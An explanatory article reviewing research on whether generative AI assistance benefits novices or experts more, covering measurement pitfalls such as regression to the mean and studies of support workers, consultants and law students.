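# Whether AI assistance benefits novices or experts more across professional fields

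## What does it mean to say that AI helps novices or experts more?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write text, computer code and analysis in reply to requests in ordinary language. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have measured how well people work with and without such systems in call centres, consultancies, software firms, clinics and classrooms. On average, people do better with AI. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of this literature, puts the productivity gain at roughly 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in field experiments.

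Researchers disagree about who gains most from AI assistance. Some find skill compression, meaning that AI narrows the performance gap between weaker and stronger people, while others find skill amplification, meaning that AI widens it. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, describes one well-known result of each kind. When a company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, the less experienced improved by 30 to 35% and the top fifth barely sped up. When researchers gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI business mentor, revenue at the stronger businesses rose by more than 15%, while the weaker ones did about 8% worse. Studies of programmers have found both patterns. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, cite three field experiments in which less experienced developers gained more, and data on more than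 160,000 developers in which the gains went mostly to the experienced.

If AI helps amateurs most, more people can attempt a biological or cyber attack. If it helps trained scientists and state teams most, the number of dangerous groups stays about the same, but each becomes more dangerous.

Researchers disagree partly about AI's actual effects. They also disagree because they use "novice" and "expert" to mean different people and calculate benefit in different ways from the same data.

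### Who counts as a novice

A novice has little experience or little measured skill at a particular task, and an expert has long experience or high measured skill at it. Because the terms depend on the task, a senior engineer who has written Java for fifteen years and starts a first project in Rust is a novice at Rust, even though much of the older skill, such as spotting a bad design, carries over. Imas describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin on 52 developers in roughly this position, who were learning a Python library that was new to them.

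Workplace studies often measure expertise by length of service, while others use a test score. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ranked consultants at Boston Consulting Group by one earlier task and treated the bottom half as lower-skilled. The firm hires around 1% of applicants, so even the lower-skilled consultants would count as experts in almost any other sample.

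Cruces and colleagues used schooling instead. The 520 Argentine adults in their less educated group had finished high school but had not completed any further qualification. They averaged 10.3 years of work experience, only about a year less than the more educated group, so they were hardly beginners at work.

Another group is professionals working outside their own field. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that experts in adjacent disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They also suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) covers the least expert group, laypeople, who look up recipes, fix appliances and seek tax advice, often with very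 little knowledge of the subject.

A single study can span several of these groups. The participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) ranged from undergraduate science students to expert red teamers, who probe AI systems for dangerous behaviour. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats skill at using AI as a separate kind of human capital, and a first-year student may have more of it than a veteran surgeon.

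### Absolute gain, relative gain and the gap

Suppose a novice and an expert take a test marked out of 100, first without AI and then with it. The absolute gain is the score with AI minus the score without it. The relative gain is the score with AI divided by the score without it. The gap is the expert's score minus the novice's.

| | Without AI | With AI | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Passes at 80? |
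|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 | 40 | 20 points | 2.0 times | No |
| Expert | 60 | 85 | 25 points | 1.4 times | Only with AI |
| Gap | 40 | 45 | | | |

Whether AI helps the novice or the expert more depends on how the same four scores are compared. The novice's score doubles from 20 to 40, while the expert's rises from 60 to 85. The expert gains more points, and the gap grows from 40 to 45, so in points this is skill amplification. But the ratio of the expert's score to the novice's falls from 3 to about 2.1, which favours the novice. The novice's lost marks fall by a quarter (80 to 60) and the expert's by more than half (40 to 15), so a relative measure of errors favours the expert.

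Who benefits more also depends on whether there is a pass mark. If only scores of 80 or more count, AI lets the expert pass, but the novice still fails. With a pass mark of 30, only the novice needs AI to pass, since the expert's score was already high enough. How far each person starts from the pass mark can matter more than how much their score rises.

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studies a first-year economics course at a British university. Students received AI-generated study materials, checked by a tutor, for one half of the course but not the other. The average advantage looks modest, at 2.34 marks out of 50, but the share of marks below the boundary for an upper-second grade, which many employers use to screen applicants, fell by 24.7 percentage points. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks, and there was no significant effect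 at any threshold above 31 marks. When Dang and Nguyen removed the lowest scorers from the previous year's comparison group, the average effect weakened but the boundary effect remained. The main doubt is that students may have moved revision time toward the half with the new materials, which would raise those marks without anyone learning more economics overall.

Safety researchers usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, typically the internet. Uplift can be absolute or relative, and the two measures can point to different groups. Chan and colleagues expect state actors to receive less relative uplift than amateurs because their baseline is already high, but even a modest improvement could have greater absolute significance when a state adds it to specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

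### How a measurement can mislead

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy for experts to improve on. Someone who scores 97 out of 100 without AI can gain at most 3 points, while someone who scores 50 can gain up to 50, so the data will show a narrower gap regardless of how much AI helps experts on harder work. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak participants fail with or without help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports something close to a floor effect. Its laboratory protocols proved considerably harder for novices than pilot testing had suggested, which may have left the trial too weak to detect a real benefit. Cruces and colleagues piloted their task to avoid both problems. Their less educated group gained 1.242 standard deviations (a unit based on the spread of scores) and their more educated group gained 0.834,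 which cut the gap from 0.548 to 0.139. Scores among the AI users stayed spread out, so the gap did not narrow because everyone reached full marks.

Regression to the mean is harder to see. Any single score is part skill and part luck. People at the bottom of a ranking tend to have had bad luck and people at the top good luck, and neither lasts. If two tests have the same average and spread and their scores correlate at 0.5, a group that scored 10 points below average on the first will score about 5 points below on the second, and a group that scored 10 points above will fall to about 5 above. Low scorers would therefore appear to improve and high scorers to decline even if nobody used AI.

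The consultant experiment is vulnerable to this problem. It compares skill groups using only the AI users' scores on the first and main tasks, without the control group. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, quotes the result as an improvement of about 43% for the initially weaker consultants and 17% for the top half. But the first score predicted the second poorly. Across the experiment, a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the main one, after allowing for AI access. The first score may have been noisy, or inventing a drink and launching a shoe may require different skills. AI may also have narrowed the differences between consultants, since two-thirds of the sample used it. Some of the gap between 43% and 17% would probably have appeared without AI, and splitting the control group into the same halves would show how much.

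A correlation between starting score and gain has the same weakness. *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, a 2026 study of 38 children telling stories with and without an AI system, reports a correlation of −0.730 between a child's score without AI and the child's gain from it. The score without AI enters this calculation twice, once as the starting point and once, subtracted, in the gain, so two unrelated sets of scores with equal spread would give about −0.7 by arithmetic alone. The apparent strong compression could mean that AI wiped out real differences between the children, or that the scores without AI were mostly luck. Splitting the raters into separate groups reduced the problem, but according to the paper, only an independent earlier test could remove it.

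The effect of having access to a tool also differs from the effect of using it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment among support workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, grouped into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. The weakest fifth used the AI in 39.3% of chats and the strongest in 18.3%. Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 6.6% for the weakest and 4.0% for the strongest. Use cut it by 16.8% for the weakest and 18.3% for the strongest, which are close enough to call equal. The effect of access is roughly the effect of use multiplied by how often people use the tool (for the weakest fifth, 16.8% × 0.393 = 6.6%), so the weakest workers gained more from access mainly because they used the AI more often. The biggest effect of use, 46.2%, was in the middle fifth, which a comparison of novices with experts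 would miss.

An employer buying licences for a whole department wants to know the effect of access. Someone worried about a determined attacker should care more about the effect of use, since the attacker will presumably use whatever helps. But estimates of the effect of use describe only the people whose use changed because their access did. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* estimates efficiency gains of 76 to 176% on this basis, and acknowledges that its method picks out the households whose browsing overlapped most with what ChatGPT does well.

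Finally, researchers often count output without checking its quality. At Alibaba, the strongest fifth of workers identified problems faster with AI access, so measuring speed alone would show a gain for everybody. But their customer ratings fell by 0.283 points on a five-point scale, and more of their customers came back with the same issue within three days. Regression to the mean cannot explain the fall in ratings, because Ni and colleagues compared workers with and without access within each fifth. Counting lines of code to measure programming has the same problem, because a tool that writes long code will raise the count whether or not the software improves.

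### What each kind of study can show

A randomized controlled trial gives the best evidence that AI caused a difference, because it assigns AI at random and the groups should differ in nothing else on average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that testing whether AI's effect is bigger for novices than for experts takes about four times as many participants as measuring its overall effect. The test subtracts one estimated effect from another, each measured on half the participants, which doubles the margin of error. Many trials large enough to show that AI helps are therefore too small to show whether it helps novices or experts more.

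Trials also usually give novices and experts the same task. Lichtinger objects that juniors and seniors do different work in practice. A first-year associate at a law firm drafts memos while a partner manages clients, so a trial in which both write the same memo cannot show how AI affects either job. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, over 70% of experiments use simple, well-defined tasks, on which novices tend to gain more. They found mixed evidence for complex tasks. A count of published trials will therefore lean toward the conclusion that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, even if most skilled work is complex.

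Studies of staggered rollouts follow real work for longer. An employer gives the tool to some teams or offices before others, and researchers compare the change among teams that have it with the change over the same months among teams still waiting. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. It fails if, for example, managers gave the tool first to teams that were already improving. Imas describes a study by Chen and Stratton that used the dates on which 500 firms bought AI coding tools. Coding activity rose by 8.5%, but overall output did not rise. Only about half of the engineers had started using the tools even 18 months after purchase, so a rollout study can badly understate AI's effect on the people who use it.

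Usage data, such as activity logs and surveys linked to tax records, show who uses AI when nobody assigns it. They tend to show more use among people who are already ahead. In Danish records on 18,000 workers, which Imas also reviews, those who adopted ChatGPT had been earning more before it existed. But workers were slightly less likely to adopt it with each extra year of experience, so whether experts use AI more depends on whether expertise is defined by pay or experience. Usage data alone also cannot separate the effect of AI from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. If the best programmers adopt it first, their output will look better than everyone else's even if the tool has no effect.

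For dangerous uses of AI, novices are also much easier to study than experts. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, published lessons from a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology with either AI or the internet alone. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. It directly addressed only what novices could do, and its results depended on participants' ability to use the AI as well as on the AI itself. For example, 40% of them never uploaded an image, which might have helped them troubleshoot. A comparable trial of expert teams would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

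## Why did the weakest customer-support workers gain most?

The customer-support study that Imas describes is the best-known evidence that AI narrows skill gaps. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers for a large American company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered typed questions from American business owners about things like payroll, taxes and lost passwords. With an AI assistant, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The weakest fifth resolved 36% more, while the strongest fifth showed no significant change. (The figures of 14% and 34% that sometimes appear instead come from the draft that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond circulated in 2023.)

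### How the assistant worked and who received it

The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is far weaker than current ones. An outside AI firm trained it further on past support chats, using data on how long each chat took and whether the worker solved the problem. The firm gave extra weight to chats by top performers. It also trained the model to prefer replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents.

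During a live chat, the assistant showed the worker suggested replies and links to the company's documentation. Customers never saw the suggestions, and the worker could send, edit or ignore them. The assistant offered nothing on topics where it had too little data.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online class, which only two people could teach, and the budget covered a limited number of places. People on the same team therefore started months apart. The share of the average team with access rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered rollout to estimate the assistant's effect.

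Managers chose who got the assistant first, which is the main weakness of this design. Workers who later got it were already resolving 2.0 issues per hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never got it. The method allows for a fixed difference like this, but not for managers picking people who were already improving. Two checks suggest the benefit is real. When the researchers used the date a worker's team first got access, instead of the worker's own date, the estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 issues per hour. A small randomized pilot found a gain of 0.20, although only 22 workers received the assistant and the researchers did not know who had been in the control group. Estimates from other statistical methods range from 0.22 to 0.58, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction.

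Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by ranking workers on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, averaged over three months. They separately grouped workers by how long they had been in the job when they got access to the AI.

| Skill before access | Extra issues resolved per hour | Time in job at access | Extra issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
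| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Third fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The bottom fifth of workers gained much more than the middle three fifths, which all gained similar amounts. The top fifth gained almost nothing, so the gap between the weakest and strongest workers narrowed in both absolute and relative terms. With AI assistance, the weaker workers also solved a larger share of problems and got better customer ratings. Both measures fell by a small but statistically significant amount among the top fifth and among people with more than a year in the job.

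Regression to the mean probably explains little of this. Averaging skill over three months removes some of the luck, and the top third's raw output kept rising after they got access. The tenure estimates avoid the problem because length of service doesn't depend on luck. But new workers improve quickly with or without AI, and the tenure estimates, unlike the skill estimates, don't adjust for the experience workers gained during the study, so some of the 0.71 is probably ordinary learning.

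Comparing people at the same point in the job is cleaner. New workers all started out resolving about 1.8 issues per hour. Those without AI took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start took two months. A third group improved at the same pace as the workers without AI until it got the assistant in its fifth month, and faster afterwards.

### Did the assistant spread the best workers' habits?

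Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. Good support workers know things that are hard to write down as rules, such as when to ask another question before suggesting a fix, but their chats contain examples. A model trained on chats that ended well, with extra weight on the best workers' chats, can reproduce those patterns for anybody. Its suggested replies are then better than what a newcomer would have written, but close to what a top worker would have written anyway.

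If this is right, the weaker workers should start to write more like the stronger ones. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, chats by the top and bottom fifths of workers held steady at 0.55 without AI and scored 0.61 with it. That increase is not trivial, because a top worker's own chats from before and after AI scored only 0.67.

Similar writing is weak evidence by itself, since any two people who copy from the same assistant will sound more alike. Better evidence is that weak and strong workers followed the suggestions about equally often, yet the weak workers' writing changed more, as one would expect if the suggestions already resembled top workers' writing. However, the mix of customer problems may also have shifted, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

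The explanation also predicts that AI should help most with problems that workers have rarely seen but that appear often enough in the training data. Even a new worker can reset a password, but few know how to deduct child support from an employee's wages. With AI assistance, chats on the two most common topics, which made up half of all chats, became 10.7% shorter. Chats on moderately rare topics became 13.6% shorter, and those on the rarest topics 11.8%. The difference between the last two figures is small compared with their margins of error, so it is weak evidence that AI helps less with the rarest topics.

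Among topics that were equally common overall, AI shortened chats by 14.2% on the topics a worker had handled least and by 10.0% on those the worker had handled most. This helps explain why newcomers gained so much, since almost every topic is unfamiliar to them in the first month.

Workers who followed more suggestions also gained more. The fifth of workers who followed the most suggestions in their first month improved by close to 25%, and the fifth who followed the fewest improved by about 10%. But workers may follow more suggestions because the suggestions help them more, so this doesn't show that those who followed few would gain as much by following more.

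Some of the benefit may have come from help that didn't depend on top workers' habits. The assistant made workers' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines, which any good language model could do. Its links to documents also saved workers from searching. The study supports the idea that the AI spread good habits, but it doesn't show how much of the 15% gain came from this.

### Did workers learn, or only borrow the skill?

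Workers who have learned from the assistant, rather than just copied its suggestions, should still do better than before when it is unavailable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by looking at software outages. During large outages, workers who had been using AI still finished chats about 15 to 25% faster than before they first got it. The benefit was small for people who had used the assistant for about a month and larger after three months. It appeared among those who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

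This suggests learning, but the evidence is weak. Outages were rare, and the estimates range from chats almost nine minutes shorter to chats slightly longer, depending on how long the worker had had access to the assistant. In the same analysis, chats were already getting shorter before workers received the assistant, by more than three minutes among those who later followed it closely. Some of the apparent learning may therefore be a continuation of that trend. The researchers could also measure only the length of these chats, not whether the worker solved the problem.

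The workers at the software company who copied from the AI most seemed to learn the most, but experiments on other tasks have found the opposite. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their performance at first, but once they lost access, their performance dropped sharply and they gave up more easily. The harm was greatest among people who used AI to get direct answers.

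The kind of work may explain the difference. A support worker sees how the customer responds to each suggestion and will probably meet the same problem again, so a copied reply also serves as a worked example. The answer to one mathematics question is much less useful for the next. How people use AI may matter too. In the two problem-solving studies in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who stayed mentally engaged while using AI did better afterwards without it, although the design does not establish that engagement was the cause. The outages suggest that support workers had not become helpless without AI, but they are much weaker evidence that the workers had become more skilled.

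### What happened at Alibaba

The randomized experiment at Alibaba has a stronger design. Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 support workers who mostly helped customers with refunds on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them had access to an assistant built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. At the start of each chat, it suggested what the problem was and what to do about it. The worker could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

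Chats lasted about eight minutes, compared with about 40 at the American company, and a worker typically had two or three open at once. Everyone in the experiment had been in the job for less than a year, and most for four or five months. The "top performers" here are therefore highly rated newcomers, although the American company considered anyone with more than six months' experience "very experienced".

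On average, access helped workers identify the problem 8.2% faster, which saved about three seconds, and shortened the whole chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same issue within three days. This makes sense because Alibaba's rules determine what a worker can offer, however quickly the worker identifies the problem.

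The averages hide large differences between workers. The table shows the effect of access to AI assistance on workers grouped by their customer ratings before the experiment.

| Earlier customer ratings | Chats in which workers used AI | Change in chat length | Change in customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | −5.9% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | −1.6%* | +0.19 |
| Third fifth | 21.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
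| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | +0.3%* | −0.02* |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | +1.3%* | −0.28 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The changes in ratings are probably exaggerated. Random assignment rules out regression to the mean only if researchers compare workers with AI to workers in the same fifth without it. Ni and colleagues adjust for daily changes across all workers together and list no separate adjustment for each fifth. If some workers were in the bottom fifth because of bad luck, their recovery would then look like a benefit of AI.

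The raw figures fit this concern. Ratings for the bottom fifth with AI rose from 2.18 to 2.98, a gain of 0.80. The estimated effect of AI is 0.81, which covers the whole gain and so attributes none of it to the recovery that unlucky workers would have made anyway. The same problem could explain part of the fall at the top after all.

Other measures are less vulnerable, because Ni and colleagues did not use them to sort the workers. Chats became significantly shorter for the bottom fifth but not for the top fifth. The share of customers who returned within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points among the top fifth. So the pattern is probably real, but the true effects on ratings may be much smaller than the table shows.

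### Why did the top performers do worse?

Ni and colleagues think that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked well for top performers, who were used to moving between several customers at once. When they used AI, they spent about 24% more time in other chats while the first customer waited. They also took longer to reply, mainly after the opening stage, when the assistant was no longer offering suggestions. In the closing stage, their response time rose by 17.4%. Customers who came back within ten minutes may well have felt abandoned halfway through, and their share rose by 3.5 percentage points. There was no clear change in later returns.

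This explanation is plausible but not proven. The overall increase in time spent on other chats was only borderline significant. Ni and colleagues also point out that about half of the top performers' switches were to the opening stage of another chat, but the same was true of every other group, so this does little to explain why top performers in particular did worse. Workers also chose when to switch, and the researchers call their evidence suggestive.

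An obvious alternative is that top performers trusted the AI too much. Ni and colleagues doubt this for several reasons:

- Top performers used the assistant in fewer than one in five chats, about half as often as the weakest workers.
- They were somewhat more likely to accept a suggestion when its diagnosis matched the category they later recorded (19.7%) than when it did not (15.5%).
- In a survey five months later, 62% of high performers agreed that the suggestions helped their work, compared with 71% of low performers.
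- Their replies did not slow down in the opening stage, where they had to judge the suggestions.

These points make widespread over-reliance unlikely, but they don't rule it out in the chats where top performers did use AI. Their gap between matching and non-matching suggestions was only about four percentage points, and the weakest workers had a similar gap (40.4% versus 37.0%), so neither group seems to have been very good at spotting a wrong diagnosis. The measure is crude, though, because it uses keywords to sort suggestions into five broad categories.

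Ni and colleagues also checked whether top performers got harder cases or worse suggestions. The mix of problems was similar across the groups, and the AI's diagnosis matched the final category about as often for the best workers as for the weakest.

Over-reliance is a more serious possibility at the American company. Its top workers increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though they gained little speed and their quality slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted them, or that they accepted an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. But divided attention could also explain this result. With AI, the top fifth handled slightly more chats per hour without finishing individual chats any faster, so they were presumably serving more customers at once.

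If top workers stop writing their own replies, the assistant may eventually get worse too, because the company trains it on their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this during the study. Workers who started using the assistant later, with a more recent version, benefited about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

### What is special about support work

Both studies found that the weakest workers gained most and that quality fell somewhat among the strongest. Less experienced workers also seem to have gained more in a third field experiment, according to Ni and colleagues. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes this experiment, a year-long trial by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations.

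The two main studies differ on why the weakest workers gained more. At Alibaba, much of their larger gain in identifying problems came from using the assistant more often. At the American company, strong and weak workers followed suggestions at similar rates, so the weaker workers must have gained more from each suggestion. The American workers resolved more issues per hour with no change in average customer satisfaction, while the Alibaba workers got better ratings without permanently solving more problems.

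Several features of support work help weaker workers gain more from AI. The same problems come up constantly, so a company has thousands of examples of good answers. At the American company, 16 topics accounted for more than 90% of chats. Both companies used an assistant built for the job and trained on real support chats. Suggestions appeared automatically, so workers did not have to know what to ask. A novice using a general chatbot has to describe the problem first, which is often the hard part.

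The suggestions were also good enough to help, and workers could easily ignore the bad ones. Judging by the Alibaba figures, the AI's diagnosis matched the worker's final category in roughly two-thirds of chats, and some of the mismatches were harmless, such as a general offer of help. Workers took about six to eight seconds to accept or reject a suggestion. Those at the American company followed only 38% of suggestions and still improved. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) describes a less helpful tool, used in a call centre where workers had to correct or delete most of the text it entered into their forms.

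Whether the best workers benefit may also depend on how good the AI is. They can learn little from an assistant that imitates them. An assistant more capable than they are might help them too, but the GPT-3 system at the American company was too weak to test this.

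## What happened to consultants, writers and lawyers?

Consultants, writers and lawyers do more varied work than support workers, and researchers have mostly tested them with general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The weaker performers still tend to gain most. But in some experiments the strongest performers did worse with AI, and on one task consultants as a whole did too.

Noy and Zhang (2023) found an early sign that AI narrows skill gaps in writing. In their online experiment, 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks with or without ChatGPT. According to Cruces and colleagues, access to ChatGPT raised quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83 standard deviations, and people who had performed worse at the start gained more. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.45 would move an average writer ahead of about two-thirds of the people working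 without AI.

### The consulting experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran their experiment at Boston Consulting Group in 2023 and published the final version in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The 758 participants were early-career consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. One group worked without AI, a second used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after receiving short videos and documents on writing good prompts.

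About half of the consultants invented a new shoe and planned its launch. They answered up to 18 questions, which ranged from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. The other half solved a business strategy case. Both assignments were realistic and similarly complex, but the researchers had tested them beforehand to make sure that GPT-4 did the first well and the second badly.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* takes its title from this contrast. The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between tasks that an AI does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it does badly. It is hard to tell which side a task falls on, and a single consulting project can contain tasks on both sides.

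| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe launch** | | | |
| Quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Strategy case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe launch, AI users answered more questions, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The graders were business students, who might have mistaken fluent writing for good ideas, but three people with footwear design experience regraded the answers and found a slightly larger benefit.

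The widely quoted gains of 43% for the weaker half and 17% for the stronger half come from the 2023 draft. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the published version, gives 31% and 11%. The weaker half still gained more, but regression to the mean probably explains some of the difference, as it did with the old figures.

Relative to the average score, consultants' scores varied about as much with AI as without it. The standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training, or about 10% of the average in each group. This comparison, which doesn't depend on the first task, suggests that AI didn't make the consultants more alike overall. AI may have closed part of the gap between initially weaker and stronger consultants while opening new gaps, perhaps between people who used it well and people who used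 it badly.

### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

For the strategy case, the researchers wanted a problem that consultants could not solve by pasting the instructions into GPT-4. They started from the kind of case the firm uses in job interviews. Consultants had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders.

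The interview notes contained details that changed how to read the numbers in the spreadsheet, which looked complete without them. A careful reader could find these details, but GPT-4 tended to miss them and recommend the wrong brand, even when it had the instructions, the data and the interviews.

Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand, averaged across the two AI groups. Because this is a net effect, at least 19% of AI users probably got the case wrong when they would have got it right on their own. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more persuasive, including the wrong ones, so a manager who read only the final recommendation could have had more trouble spotting a mistake.

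Consultants who received prompt training did worse than those who had GPT-4 without it, although the difference was only borderline significant. The training may have made them more confident in the tool or more likely to hand the whole problem to it.

It is unclear whether skill protected consultants from being misled by AI. Those who had solved a similar case earlier, without AI, were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve this one, and those in their first year at the firm were about 12 points less likely. But these figures are averages across all consultants, including those without AI, so they show that better consultants did better overall, but not whether AI misled them less. That would require comparing AI's effect on stronger and weaker consultants, which the published article does not report for the strategy case.

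The experiment shows that being able to solve a problem is not enough to avoid being misled by AI. Most of the consultants could solve the case without help, and they had good reason to try, since the bottom 5% of performers lost a form of recognition that counted toward their bonus. Many of them seem to have skipped verification, which means checking the AI's output and rejecting or repairing what is wrong. Harvard Business School's summary attributes the errors to consultants trusting GPT-4's analysis, and the shorter working times fit this explanation.

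The 19-point fall comes from a single case, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it, so it does not show how much AI harms consultants' work in general. The model dates from April 2023 and is far weaker than current ones, which might well spot the clues in the interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can move any task inside the frontier. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which tasks AI gets wrong today. It is better evidence that skilled people can fail to notice when AI is wrong, although more reliable models would give them fewer chances to make this mistake.

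### Law students

The most dramatic results for lawyers come from a study with a weak design. In Choi and Schwarcz's *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), 48 law students took one exam without AI and then a second with GPT-4. Students at the bottom of the class did much better with GPT-4, while those at the top did worse. Duncan, in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, puts the changes at +45% and −20%.

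If the first paper also determined who counted as weak or strong, regression to the mean would push the two groups in these directions. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), a later article by the same researchers and a colleague, acknowledges several limitations in how the exam study measured this effect.

There is also a plausible reason why AI could hurt the best students. When Choi and Schwarcz had GPT-4 take the exams alone with basic prompts, it performed at the level of a mediocre student. If students hand in something close to what GPT-4 writes, their marks will move toward that level, raising the weakest students' marks and lowering the strongest students'. With the best prompts, GPT-4 alone beat both the average student and the average student who used it. So the typical student was not getting the most out of the model, and some may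 have made its answers worse.

Choi and colleagues followed this with a randomized controlled trial in the summer of 2023. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota each drafted four documents typical of a junior lawyer's work: a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. They first had several hours of training in GPT-4, and the graders did not know who had used it.

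GPT-4 made little difference to quality. On a four-point grading scale, the average changes on the four tasks were +0.17, +0.24, +0.07 and −0.07. It had a much larger effect on the time taken, which fell by 12% to 32% depending on the task.

On the tasks where GPT-4 was most useful, it narrowed the gap in quality by improving weaker students' work significantly more than stronger students' work. The trial measured skill by each student's marks on tasks done without AI. But GPT-4 saved slow and fast students about the same amount of time, so the gap in minutes stayed about the same and fast students saved a larger share of their time. The trial had only 60 students, so it gives at best a rough estimate of how the benefit varied with skill.

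*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning et al., 2026; first released in 2025) tested two newer tools in a trial with upper-level law students, 127 of them according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). The tools were o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and uses them in its answers.

Both o1-preview and Vincent AI clearly improved the quality of the work, unlike GPT-4. They also raised productivity in five of six tasks, by a statistically significant 50 to 130%. o1-preview deepened students' legal analysis, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented facts or citations. These are average effects, so they don't show whether weaker students still gained more.

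A more recent trial does compare stronger and weaker work. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz describe it in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026). About 100 upper-level students at Minnesota worked through one assignment on an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, sets out its four stages:

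1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a summary of the legal rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to write a memo applying the rule to a client's problem. Nobody had AI, but students could look at their own summaries.
4. Everyone used Gemini to revise the memo in 20 minutes.

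At the first stage, AI users worked faster and their summaries were 50 to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also wrote better memos at the third stage, when nobody had AI. The researchers had expected them to do worse later because they had done less of the thinking themselves.

Schwarcz thinks AI helped students understand the rule. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, he points out that the advantage disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first summary. But the students had those summaries in front of them as they wrote, so someone with a better summary could write a better memo without understanding the rule any better. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of understanding because students answered them from memory, and on those the AI users did no worse.

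The results of the revision stage resembled those of the exam study. Weaker memos often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. The researchers had expected AI to improve everyone's work. Schwarcz speculates that tired students with only 20 minutes left accepted changes that blurred their careful wording.

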